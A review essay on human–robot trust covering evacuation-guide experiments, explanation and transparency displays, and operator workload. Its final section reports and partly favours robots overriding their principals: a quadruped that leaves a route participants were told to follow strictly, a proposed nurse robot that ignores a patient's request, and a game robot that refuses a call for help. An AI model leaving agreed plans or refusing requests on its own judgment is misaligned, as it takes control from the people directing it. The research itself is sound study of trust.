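The robot in the smoke gave no reason for its directions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) examines whether giving a reason would make people follow a robot, and whether the reason had to be a good one.

They took the second question from a 1978 study in which the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the person added only "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. Langer and her colleagues called this kind of explanation placebic, meaning that it has the form of a reason but contains no relevant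 information. They concluded that people often respond to the form of a familiar request without thinking about its content. When the person had 20 pages, however, the placebic reason did no better than the bare request (24% in both cases), and only the real reason helped (42%).

Nayyar and colleagues recruited 240 people on Mechanical Turk and put them in a simulated office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room in a figure of eight around some cubicles, a detour that 64% of people in a pilot study rated as bad guidance. Then an emergency began, and a countdown appeared on the screen. A crowd of animated figures ran left, while the robot stood at the door and pointed right. The two exits were equally far away. Each participant saw one of four messages from the robot. The comparison with a silent robot comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulated office. The counts in the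 table were calculated from the published percentages.

| The robot's message | Followed the robot | Mean time to get out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% (7 of 59) | 30.2 s |
| "would you like to follow me?" | 22% (13 of 59) | 36.6 s |
| "… because I am a robot?" | 25% (15 of 60) | 30.9 s |
| "… because I am an emergency robot?" | 32% (19 of 60) | 33.7 s |
| "… because I know the closest exit?" | 44% (26 of 59) | 32.2 s |

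Nayyar and colleagues' data do not establish the claim in their abstract that explanations make people more likely to follow a robot "even if these messages are uninformative". When the robot gave the placebic message, "Because I am a robot", 25% of people followed it, which did not differ significantly from the 12% who followed the silent robot. The researchers acknowledge this in their conclusions and leave the question to future work.

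A placebic effect should also be measured against the bare request rather than silence, because Langer's claim was that an empty reason adds something to a request. Here it added two people, or three percentage points. The other ten of the 13 points between silence and the placebic message came with the request alone. With the margin of error, the three-point difference could be anywhere from about −12 to +18 points, so the experiment can neither confirm a placebic effect nor rule out a sizeable one. Reliably detecting a three-point difference would require about 3,000 people in each group.

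Three comparisons were statistically significant. More people followed the "emergency robot" than the silent one, and more followed the robot that claimed to know the closest exit than followed either the silent robot or the one that only asked. But five groups allow ten such comparisons, and after the usual strict correction for testing that many, only the difference between 12% and 44% remains significant. Even that comparison uses a silent group from a different experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups.

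So content probably does matter, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. The most effective message therefore won people over with a claim that gave them no good reason to choose that exit, and they had no time to check it. Robinette and colleagues had seen the same thing in their simulated office, where the robot that had taken a detour told some people, "This exit is closer." The exit was about as far away as the marked one, yet significantly more people followed than when the robot gave no message, and none of them tried to verify it. An empty speech bubble over the robot's head had no significant effect, so it was not enough for the robot to attract attention. (Robinette and colleagues dropped everyone who could not recall the robot's message, which left more attentive people in the groups that had received one.)

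In the terms of the inspection example, "I know the closest exit" is a persuasive explanation, because it would sound just as good from a robot leading people into the fire.

The questionnaires suggest that people were not deeply convinced. Only 38% believed that the robot would find an exit quickly, fewer than the 44% who followed the robot with the best message. And 47% reported choosing the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only about 31% of those who saw a message ended up in the corridor to its exit, so an experimenter with only the questionnaire would have overestimated how many people followed by about half. Some may have set off after the robot and changed their minds.

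Nayyar and colleagues also tested whether a fuller explanation works better. They gave another 120 people either the sentence about the closest exit or a message of more than 60 words. The long message said that an emergency had occurred elsewhere in the building, that the robot knew where, that it had learned all the exits, and that it could use its camera to find the nearest clear one. People who got the long message were no more likely to follow the robot (39%, against 42% for the short version), and they took 7.47 seconds longer to get out. That is a serious delay in an evacuation that lasts about half a minute. The result is consistent with the training of human emergency staff, who learn to avoid conversation. However, the evidence for the delay may be weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the test statistic printed beside it (t = 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom)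 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

### A robot that admits it got lost

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) simulated the emergency in a virtual reality headset in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, because a realistic physical evacuation is hard to stage. The largest result so far comes from a University of California, Merced experiment with about 300 students, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026.

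Hong Yeon-ju (2026) reports in the Korean news outlet Insight that the researchers made the simulation realistic by copying their own laboratory, down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, students heard screams and breaking glass. In both scenarios, the guide robot first took two wrong turns and admitted each one, then announced an emergency and asked the student to follow. Overall, 59% of students followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or the gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one without a human shape. Students who liked robots more were also more likely to follow.

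In this experiment, unlike the main one at Georgia Tech, the robot's advice was clearly bad. The design also addresses the objection that people in an experiment assume they are supposed to follow the robot. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's procedure for the shooting scenario. The students believe they are giving feedback on possible new campus buildings. In the first building, the robot reminds them that they may go anywhere, then follows them for two minutes while they explore. It also tells them that they can use any visible exit at any time. In the second building, after the robot has got lost, gunfire starts and figures flee to safety through nearby exits. A large whiteboard in the room offers a place to hide. The robot makes a series of poor recommendations that ends with a walk towards a distant exit near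 the shooter.

In the published procedure, a separate control group had a robot that announced an emergency, said it would power down and then did so instead of guiding them. Every student in this group fled or hid, which shows that they took the danger seriously and could find safety by themselves. Because they had not begun to follow the robot, the result does not show that people already following a bad guide would turn back once it shut down.

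Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* stresses that people followed "even after watching the machine lose its way and admit mistakes". The experiment shows that admitting error is not enough to protect people, but not that it offers no protection. In the 2023 procedure, every robot gets lost twice and acknowledges it. Without a group whose robot got lost and kept quiet, the experiment can't show whether silence would have led 40%, 59% or 80% of people into danger.

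Two other experiments made that comparison, and neither found that admitting mistakes protected people. Admissions had no significant effect on the West Point cadets who worked with the scout robot. In Robinette and colleagues' simulated office, people were more willing to follow a robot that had taken a detour if it apologised during the alarm. The timing of an apology also matters after ordinary failures. An admission may improve people's opinion of the robot, but it doesn't help them choose an exit. A guide robot could instead warn people when a particular direction is doubtful, for instance because its map does not cover the corridor or because it has not checked whether the exit is clear, much as the scout robot did with its confidence figure. None of these experiments tested such warnings.

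General warnings do no better, judging by an earlier experiment from Holbrook's laboratory, described in *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures for less than a second each, marked as friend or enemy, and had to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of the targets. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had told participants that the robot's abilities were limited and that it could be wrong. Participants still changed their minds about two thirds of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

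Human form made only a marginal difference in the drone experiment but was associated with a 20-point gap in the evacuation. A human shape also doesn't always make people more lenient. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. Suspicion during a conversation may not carry over to choosing a way out.

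### Why people follow

The researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which contradict each other. The Georgia Tech group suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, and its label certainly encouraged people to see it as one. Holbrook's group is investigating a related idea, described in UC Merced's *How I AI*, that people feel less responsible because the robot is "in charge". Nayyar and colleagues' study provides a weak test of the authority explanation, because one of its messages differed from the placebic message only by the word "emergency". That message drew 19 followers instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

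The Merced researchers favour stress as the explanation. They argue that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and strengthens an urge to stay with others, which people extend to machines. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) similarly suggest that people in the staged fire may have fixed on the most obvious route, which was wherever the robot pointed. Many of their volunteers had not noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues add that trust may not have been involved if people saw only one way out, because they would not have been choosing to rely on the robot. Although 81% of volunteers said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, Wagner and colleagues suspect that the volunteers inferred this from what they had just done.

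Two observations count against stress as the explanation. First, people in real emergencies mostly stay calm, and *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) cites research showing that they also comply closely with directions. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) likewise describes evacuees as forming orderly crowds and following them. Calm people may therefore ordinarily follow a guide. Second, several volunteers at Georgia Tech said that they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, so fright would not explain why they followed the robot.

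A better explanation for those volunteers' behavior is that they knew they were in an experiment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the Georgia Tech researchers considered that people might have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish. The second reason is less likely at Merced, where students could explore freely, though a student could still have felt that the robot's tour was the task. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people defer to robots even with no experimenter to please. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when the robot posed as a food delivery. Of the 15 people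 who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. The passers-by did not know they were in a study, but they were not fleeing anything either, and opening a door for a robot is a smaller act than following one into smoke.

People may also follow a robot they distrust because they have no better guidance. In one of the maze experiments, participants who said they no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought poor guidance was better than none. The drone pilots also had little else to rely on, since they had seen each picture for less than a second. This explanation fits the Georgia Tech volunteers less well, because they could have left through the door they had just used to enter.

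These explanations are hard to tell apart by comparing the experiments, which differ in too many ways at once. On a screen, about a quarter of people followed a robot that made mistakes, compared with 59% in virtual reality and nearly everyone in a real corridor. Greater realism could explain the increase, but the people, the robots, the visibility of the exits and the quality of the advice also changed. Testing the explanations would require an experiment that keeps the building and the robot the same and changes one thing at a time.

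| Explanation | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Label the same robot as an emergency guide or as a delivery robot | More people follow the emergency guide |
| Stress | Sound an alarm, or calmly ask people to leave | More people follow during the alarm, above all those with the strongest bodily reactions |
| Politeness or duty to the experimenter | Start the alarm during the study, or after paying people and telling them it is over | Fewer people follow once they think the study has ended |
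| Unnoticed exit | Leave the exit sign as it is, or make it flash | Fewer people follow when the sign flashes, and those who look at it rarely do |
| No feeling of danger | Tell some people in advance that the alarm is a drill | Those who expect a drill follow just as often as the rest |

Holbrook and colleagues' system tracks where people look and can record changes in their pupils and the strength of their grip. The researchers could use these measurements to check whether the students who followed the robot were the most agitated, and whether they saw the exits they passed.

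None of these changes would show whether an explanation helps people judge the robot, because testing that requires a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The robot at Merced was always wrong once the emergency began. In Nayyar and colleagues' office, neither exit was better than the other, so following the robot, as 44% did, was neither a good decision nor a bad one. Suppose an experimenter had the robot direct half of the participants towards a clear exit and half towards a blocked one, and the message "I know the closest exit" raised the share who followed it from 22% to 44% in both halves. The message would have sent as many extra people towards the blocked exit as towards the clear one, and participants' ability to tell good directions from bad (d′) would be zero with or without it.

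*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues that robots should keep out of evacuees' way rather than guide them, citing over-trust and legal liability. A robot that doesn't guide people can't lead them into danger, but it also can't help those who walk past a nearby exit to reach a door they know, or who stay at their desks when the alarm sounds.

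## Workload of operators supervising drones, ground robots and ships

In the simulated office, the evacuation robot's long explanation delayed people by about seven seconds, and they had to read it only once. An operator supervising a group of drones may receive dozens of explanations in a shift while also watching a map, answering messages and looking out for threats.

Explanations could make an operator's work harder by adding more to read, or easier by leaving less to work out. Suppose a planning program recommends sending the slower of two drones to search a harbour at night. To check the recommendation, an operator has to look up the speed, fuel and sensors of both drones. If the program also displays the reason, that the faster drone has no night camera, the operator can skip most of that. But an operator who already knows about the camera would still have to read the explanation without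 learning anything from it.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) expected the extra reading to raise workload. They thought designers could offset part of the increase by presenting the information in well-designed graphics and by having the computer project a plan's chances of success, which operators would otherwise have to estimate themselves. Their report for the US Army Research Laboratory also introduced a model that many later experimenters used to decide what to show operators.

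### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model divides information about a machine into three levels, which match the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and foreseeing. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel and terrain. Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, how likely they are and the uncertainty about these projections, though some later experiments add uncertainty as a separate step.

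*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes how experimenters turned the levels into displays. The examples below come from a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and a program that plans missions for several vehicles, two of them called Hawk and Panther.

| | Supply robot | Mission planner |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: actions and plans | A map with the robot's location, and gauges for its resources | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" |
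| Level 2: reasoning | An icon for the robot's main motive, such as saving time | "Hawk is the fastest UAV" (drone) |
| Level 3: projected outcomes | One to three red blocks for the resources it expects to use | "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest" |
| Uncertainty | A half-transparent block for resources it might also use | "It is uncertain how long the search will take" |

Graphics can replace some of the text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal to draw the vehicles that will arrive soonest as the largest icons, and to use opacity to show how well each vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the planner had not chosen the closest vehicle.

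A display doesn't have to include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Experimenters usually add each level to the previous ones, so people who see projected outcomes also see the most information. If they do better or worse, the cause could be the kind of information or the amount.

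### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked college students to direct air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a planning program offered two plans and recommended Plan A. The students compared the vehicles' speed, coverage and equipment, considered incoming intelligence messages, and then accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B. One display showed only the plans, another added the program's reasoning, and a third added both the reasoning and the program's uncertainties.

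Bhaskara reports how often students chose correctly with the two fuller displays and how much each display improved on the one before. The figures for the plainest display are calculated from those results, and the d′ values are estimates based on the average rates of correct choices.

| | Plans only | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
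| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Ability to tell right from wrong (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The reasoning helped students accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. The uncertainty information added only two points to the acceptance of right advice but 14 points to the rejection of wrong advice. Neither the students' NASA-TLX workload ratings nor their decision times differed significantly between displays.

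Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task and again found better decisions and no significant rise in workload with the fuller displays, but this time people took longer to respond. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports the same delay in a version of the task where the experimenters had moved most of the explanatory information from the map to a separate area below it. Having to look away from the map may have slowed people down, though the display also differed in other ways.

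An explanation can slow operators down even when their workload scores don't change, because people who can take as long as they need may keep their effort steady by working more slowly. An operator with other vehicles waiting may not be able to slow down.

### Easier decisions, but no better at catching errors

Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia have used a related task in a series of experiments. Students choose between two vehicles by comparing their scores for how long they would take to arrive, how much fuel they would use and how easily others could detect them. The students also adjust these scores for conditions along the route, such as rain. A program recommends one of the vehicles. The plainer of two displays shows how much weight the program gives each score. The fuller display adds bar graphs of the adjusted scores and marks the better vehicle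 on each, so students don't have to calculate the adjustments themselves.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of six of these experiments. With the fuller display, people decided faster and rated their workload lower, as would be expected if it saved them mental arithmetic. They also accepted more correct recommendations, and their d′ rose. But they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the program.

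The students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment had become much better at rejecting wrong advice. The results may have differed because of what the displays showed when the program was wrong. In the base-defence task, the supporting information was accurate even when the recommendation was not, so it could help students find the mistake. In Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments for the 2025 paper, the fuller display reproduced the program's mistake. If the program had overlooked a patch of bad weather, the weather symbol was missing from the graph, the score was wrong, and the display could mark the wrong vehicle as better. A student could discover this only by checking the graph against the map, which the graph had seemed to make unnecessary.

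Such a display describes the program's reasoning accurately, but a faulty calculation can look as tidy as a sound one. The fuller display in these experiments also lacked statements of uncertainty, which in the base-defence task had helped most when the advice was wrong. They would not have helped here if the program could not detect what it had missed.

People may therefore have rated their workload lower partly because they were checking less. The rise in d′ shows that they also got better at telling when the program was right or wrong, rather than just becoming more willing to agree with it. Even so, the fuller display would have done little to help a supervisor whose main job is to catch the program's errors.

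In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the supporting information from the recommendation. People who received more information decided faster and reported lower workload. But the information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though they seemed to scrutinise it more closely without one. The researchers had predicted that information would help most when people had no recommendation.

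*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the fuller display helped people use the program's advice more accurately, but that showing the program's confidence did not. The program showed its confidence as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The scout robot's confidence percentages had helped its partners a great deal, but they distinguished more levels of confidence and tended to fall when the robot was wrong.

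In their 2025 experiments, with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether people would benefit from calling up the fuller display only when they wanted it. The students did so on 41% of missions, but their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. Students in the first experiment, who were asked to rate each mission's difficulty, called up the fuller display more often for missions they considered hard. They also rated their workload higher when they had the choice, perhaps because deciding whether to ask for help takes effort. Workload ratings showed no such difference in the second experiment.

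Explanations matter most when operators are busy and have less time to read them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, people used the automation's advice less accurately and reported higher workload. A more detailed display improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the effects of time pressure. Designers therefore can't count on a detailed display to make up for giving operators too many decisions.

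### A supply robot and a convoy

Operators who choose between plans can pause over each one, but a soldier walking beside a robot has to watch both the robot and the surroundings. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the main experiment on the squad's supply robot, in which people looked for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring the robot on a separate display. Each person used four versions of the display. The first showed basic information, and the next three added the robot's reasoning, then projected outcomes, then uncertainty. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask participants about the robot's status, reasoning and projected outcomes.

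Adding projected outcomes to a display of the robot's reasoning helped people understand that reasoning and predict what would happen to the robot. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the four displays.

According to the model, level 2 information supports understanding and level 3 information supports prediction. But in this experiment, people understood the reasons better only once they saw the expected results. This makes sense if a motive such as "save time" means little until a person sees how much time and fuel a route will use.

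Trust was highest with the display that showed projected outcomes but not uncertainty. This result does not show whether the display calibrated trust, because people watched the robot but never had to decide whether to overrule it.

A separate series of experiments did give people such decisions. An operator guided a convoy of vehicles through a simulated town with help from a program called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. The shortest of the messages Bhaskara quotes contained only the recommendation. A longer one added the reason, "Activity in area: Dense Fog", and the longest also included the age of the fog report, one hour.

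When people knew little about the alternative route, those given the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those given the recommendation alone. Adding the age of the report removed most of this improvement. The researchers suspect that people did not know how to interpret the age. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and the message did not indicate which was more likely.

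This extra detail did not raise overall workload, so the usual idea of information overload does not explain the result well. People who received the longest message reported more trust but made worse decisions, as did those who received no reason. Those with the longest message may have stopped interpreting it and just followed the program. An experimenter who measured only trust and workload would have judged that message a success.

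The age of a report is still useful to an operator, who should be less willing to reroute a convoy because of an old one. RoboLeader might have worked better if it had stated what the age implied, for instance that the fog could have cleared, but the experiments did not test this.

### Ship navigators

Most of these experiments used students with little experience of the job. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues instead recruited 34 ship navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024). The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, on displays with four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned manoeuvres, reasoning and input data.

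Navigators with more transparent displays had better situation awareness and reported no higher workload. Complex traffic made the task harder on every measure, except that it did not reduce navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning when the display was transparent enough. This exception matters because supervisors most need to understand an avoidance manoeuvre when several ships are close together.

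But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. In the vehicle-selection task, the fuller display had made people faster, and its graphs spared students a calculation they had to make anyway. A navigator who only wants to know which way the ship will turn does not need the reasoning, so it is one more thing to look at. This may explain the difference, although the people, tasks and measures of time also differed.

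Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with such displays in time-critical work. A navigator who learns of a planned turn ten minutes ahead has time to study the reasons for it. When only seconds remain, the planned turn should be the easiest thing to find on the screen, with the reasons available but less prominent.

### What the reviews find

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on safety-critical work, selected from 1,714 records in three databases. Workload was higher with more transparency in only two of the 17. In the others that reported on workload, transparency had no effect on it or reduced it.

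Neither of the two increases is strong evidence of mental strain. In the experiment with the squad's supply robot, people's eyes rested longer on displays with more symbols. They were probably taking in more information, but that need not have been a burden. Another experiment that tracked eye movements found no difference. The other increase, in NASA-TLX scores, came mainly from the physical demand scale, although the task was to read a screen. The experimenters thought people might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

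The many results of "no difference" also need caution. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants. An experiment in which ten people each try two displays can reliably detect only a very large change in workload, about one standard deviation. Several small experiments could therefore all miss a smaller increase.

Twelve of the 17 experiments (71%) tested people without expertise in the work. Four tested people whom the reviewers classed as experts, but two of these used ordinary car drivers. The other two were an experiment with airline pilots and a set of experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. Trained operators might find explanations less tiring because they know the symbols and can skip what they don't need, or more tiring because they already know much of what the explanations contain.

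In Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments, the effect of information about automation depended on how it was displayed. When information about automatic equipment appeared next to that equipment on the screen, along with spoken and written messages about what it was doing, operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. In another experiment, the researchers put information about a program that ran the whole plant on separate displays. The operators reported no extra workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less. As with the convoy, the workload scores did not reflect the poorer supervision.

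Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload, at least when people respond to proposals or supervise a machine that they can correct. Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many experiments, differ on whether transparency improves performance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites one by Sargent and colleagues (2023) among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

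These findings do not contradict each other as directly as they seem to, because failing to establish an improvement is not the same as establishing that there is none. An invented example shows how the number of studies matters. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, that its true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the average over k studies is then

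√[(0.5² + 0.3²) / k]

With ten studies this comes to 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. Because the interval includes zero, the analyst cannot conclude that transparency helps. If 30 studies gave the same average, the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.51, and the analyst could conclude that transparency helps.

The results also depend on what analysts count as performance. In the pooled results from Western Australia, people accepted more correct recommendations but did not reject more incorrect ones. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show a benefit because most recommendations were correct, while a meta-analysis of caught errors alone would show none. Including response times could raise or lower the average, since fuller displays sped up the students but slowed down the navigators.

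Averaging only similar experiments gives a more precise result that applies to fewer situations. The Western Australian experiments share a laboratory and nearly the same task, so their results are fairly clear for choosing between two vehicles with a program's help. They are less useful to a designer of ship displays than Rajabiyazdi's more uncertain average, which suggests that a benefit in one setting may not carry over to another.

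### How many robots can one person supervise?

When one operator supervises many robots, the workload an explanation adds depends on how long it keeps the operator from the other robots. Fan-out is a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage, based on interaction time and neglect time. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on a robot before turning to the next one. Neglect time is how long the operator can then leave that robot unattended.

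fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

In an invented example, each robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 50 seconds. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to five others, so the fan-out is (50 + 10) / 10, or 6.

| | Interaction time | Neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 s | 50 s | 6.0 |
| Explanation takes 5 s to read | 15 s | 50 s | 4.3 |
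| It also lets the operator look away for longer | 15 s | 80 s | 6.3 |

An explanation that takes five seconds to read reduces the fan-out to 4.3, or four robots in practice. If it also lets the operator safely leave the robot alone for 80 seconds, for instance by describing the next stretch of the route and any obstacles on it, the fan-out rises to 6.3. Because reading the explanation increases interaction time by half, neglect time must also increase by half, to 75 seconds, to keep the fan-out unchanged.

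Explanations can also shorten the interaction, as the bar graphs did for the students. If a graphic cut the operator's time with each robot from 10 seconds to 8, the fan-out would rise to 7.25 even if each robot could work alone for only as long as before.

The formula assumes that robots are independent, so it tends to overestimate how many one operator can manage when the robots work together. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators found a mission fairly manageable with three drones but harder with more than six. The researchers attributed this mainly to interactions between drones. Three drones form three pairs that could interfere with each other, and six form 15. The system reduced the workload by letting operators direct teams of drones instead of each drone.

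The formula's result also depends on whether neglect time means how long a robot can safely be left alone or how long the operator is willing to leave it. Suppose the explanation in the last row of the table merely sounds reassuring. The operator feels able to leave each robot for 80 seconds and takes on six of them, but the robots can still work alone for only 50. Attending to all six takes 90 seconds, so each robot waits 75 seconds for its next turn and is stuck or at risk for the last 25. That is more than a quarter of the time, even though the operator may feel no busier than before.

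## Robots that leave the agreed route or refuse a request

An operator who leaves a robot unattended may later find it somewhere it was not supposed to go. It could be lost, or it could have found a blocked road that the operator doesn't know about. If the operator assumes it is lost and takes over, the team loses the benefit of a robot that can adapt. The people who followed evacuation robots past the exit trusted them too much, but people may also trust a robot too little when they cannot see its good reason for what it does.

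### A short cut across a dry river

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly university students, went on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot. Each participant had to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter arrived, and count the red and blue barrels along the way, which stood for possible bombs. The robot chose the route and kept watch in all directions, so participants had to stay close to it.

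Participants first saw a map and a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge. The researchers told them to follow the route strictly because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. The robot kept to this route on a training mission, but on the next mission it turned off before the river came into sight.

Half the participants had a robot that never spoke. The other half had one that gave four short spoken updates per mission, and at the turn it said, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." When the team reached the riverbed, half of each group read on the screen that the crossing had worked and they had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the river had not dried up fully, quicksand had blocked the way and they had missed the supply drop.

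Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on an 11-item questionnaire at four points in each mission. The figures below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are calculated from the published averages and could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| | Before the turn | After the turn | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot explained | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Robot said nothing | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

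Trust in the silent robot dropped by about a point when it left the route, while trust in the explaining robot held steady. On the training mission, participants had trusted the two robots equally, although only one gave spoken updates. The updates therefore made no detectable difference to trust as long as the robot behaved as expected.

Participants whose mission succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more at the end than those whose mission failed. Kox and colleagues had expected failure to do less damage to trust when the robot had explained itself, but they found no sign of this. With only 20 or 21 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in how much failure reduced trust. If the effects of explanation and result are additive, final trust after a success was roughly 5.7 with an explanation and 4.9 without one, and after a failure it was roughly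 4.1 with an explanation and 3.3 without one. The difference between 4.9 and 4.1 was not significant.

The explanations did not raise reported workload on any of the six NASA-TLX scales, and participants counted the barrels equally well with and without them. This was a mild test because the robot spoke only four times per mission. With 41 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

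The robot's message at the turn showed that the change of route was deliberate and gave a reason for it. Either could have kept trust steady. Testing a third robot that announced "turning right" without mentioning the river would have separated the two effects.

*Explanations and trust* (2023), by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, offers some evidence that the reason itself matters. The researchers had 148 people watch online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and later left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four explanation conditions in the one after the detour. After the detour, participants trusted the robot less, and they held it more responsible and the human less. Trust fell least when the robot explained why it had left the path by describing what it had noticed in its surroundings.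 The message about the dry river was an explanation of this kind.

### A refused call for help

A robot that refuses a request may seem to have stopped cooperating, whereas one that takes a detour is still working towards the goal its partner gave it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a nurse robot that does not fetch a patient a glass of water because another patient nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest. The patient waiting for water may see the robot drive away without knowing why.

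People can be wary of a robot that is able to refuse commands, even before it refuses one. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) summarises an experiment in which 176 Americans watched videos of robots. Those who saw robots that could disregard human commands considered them a greater threat than did those who saw robots that could only obey.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot's refusal in a computer game of about 20 minutes. Each of the 38 players searched a burning building with a robot. Players could put out some fires alone but had to call the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call because it was helping someone leave the building, but the player could not see this. The robot came back after 30 seconds and the game went on as before.

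Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others were told that the robot could not come right now and given the reason, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." Nine times during the game, players rated how much they trusted the robot at that moment on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Just before the refusal | At the refusal | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
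| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups, by 3.21 points among players who knew the reason and 3.85 among those who didn't. With only 19 people in each group, it is unclear whether that difference was real. Players who knew the reason then regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The difference in trust at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026), though the groups were small.

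"I'm busy" is a better comparison than silence because both groups got a message, and even "busy" gives a weak reason. But the longer message was also more polite, and the words "right now" and "first" implied that the robot would come later. Some of the recovery may have happened because the robot then did what it had implied.

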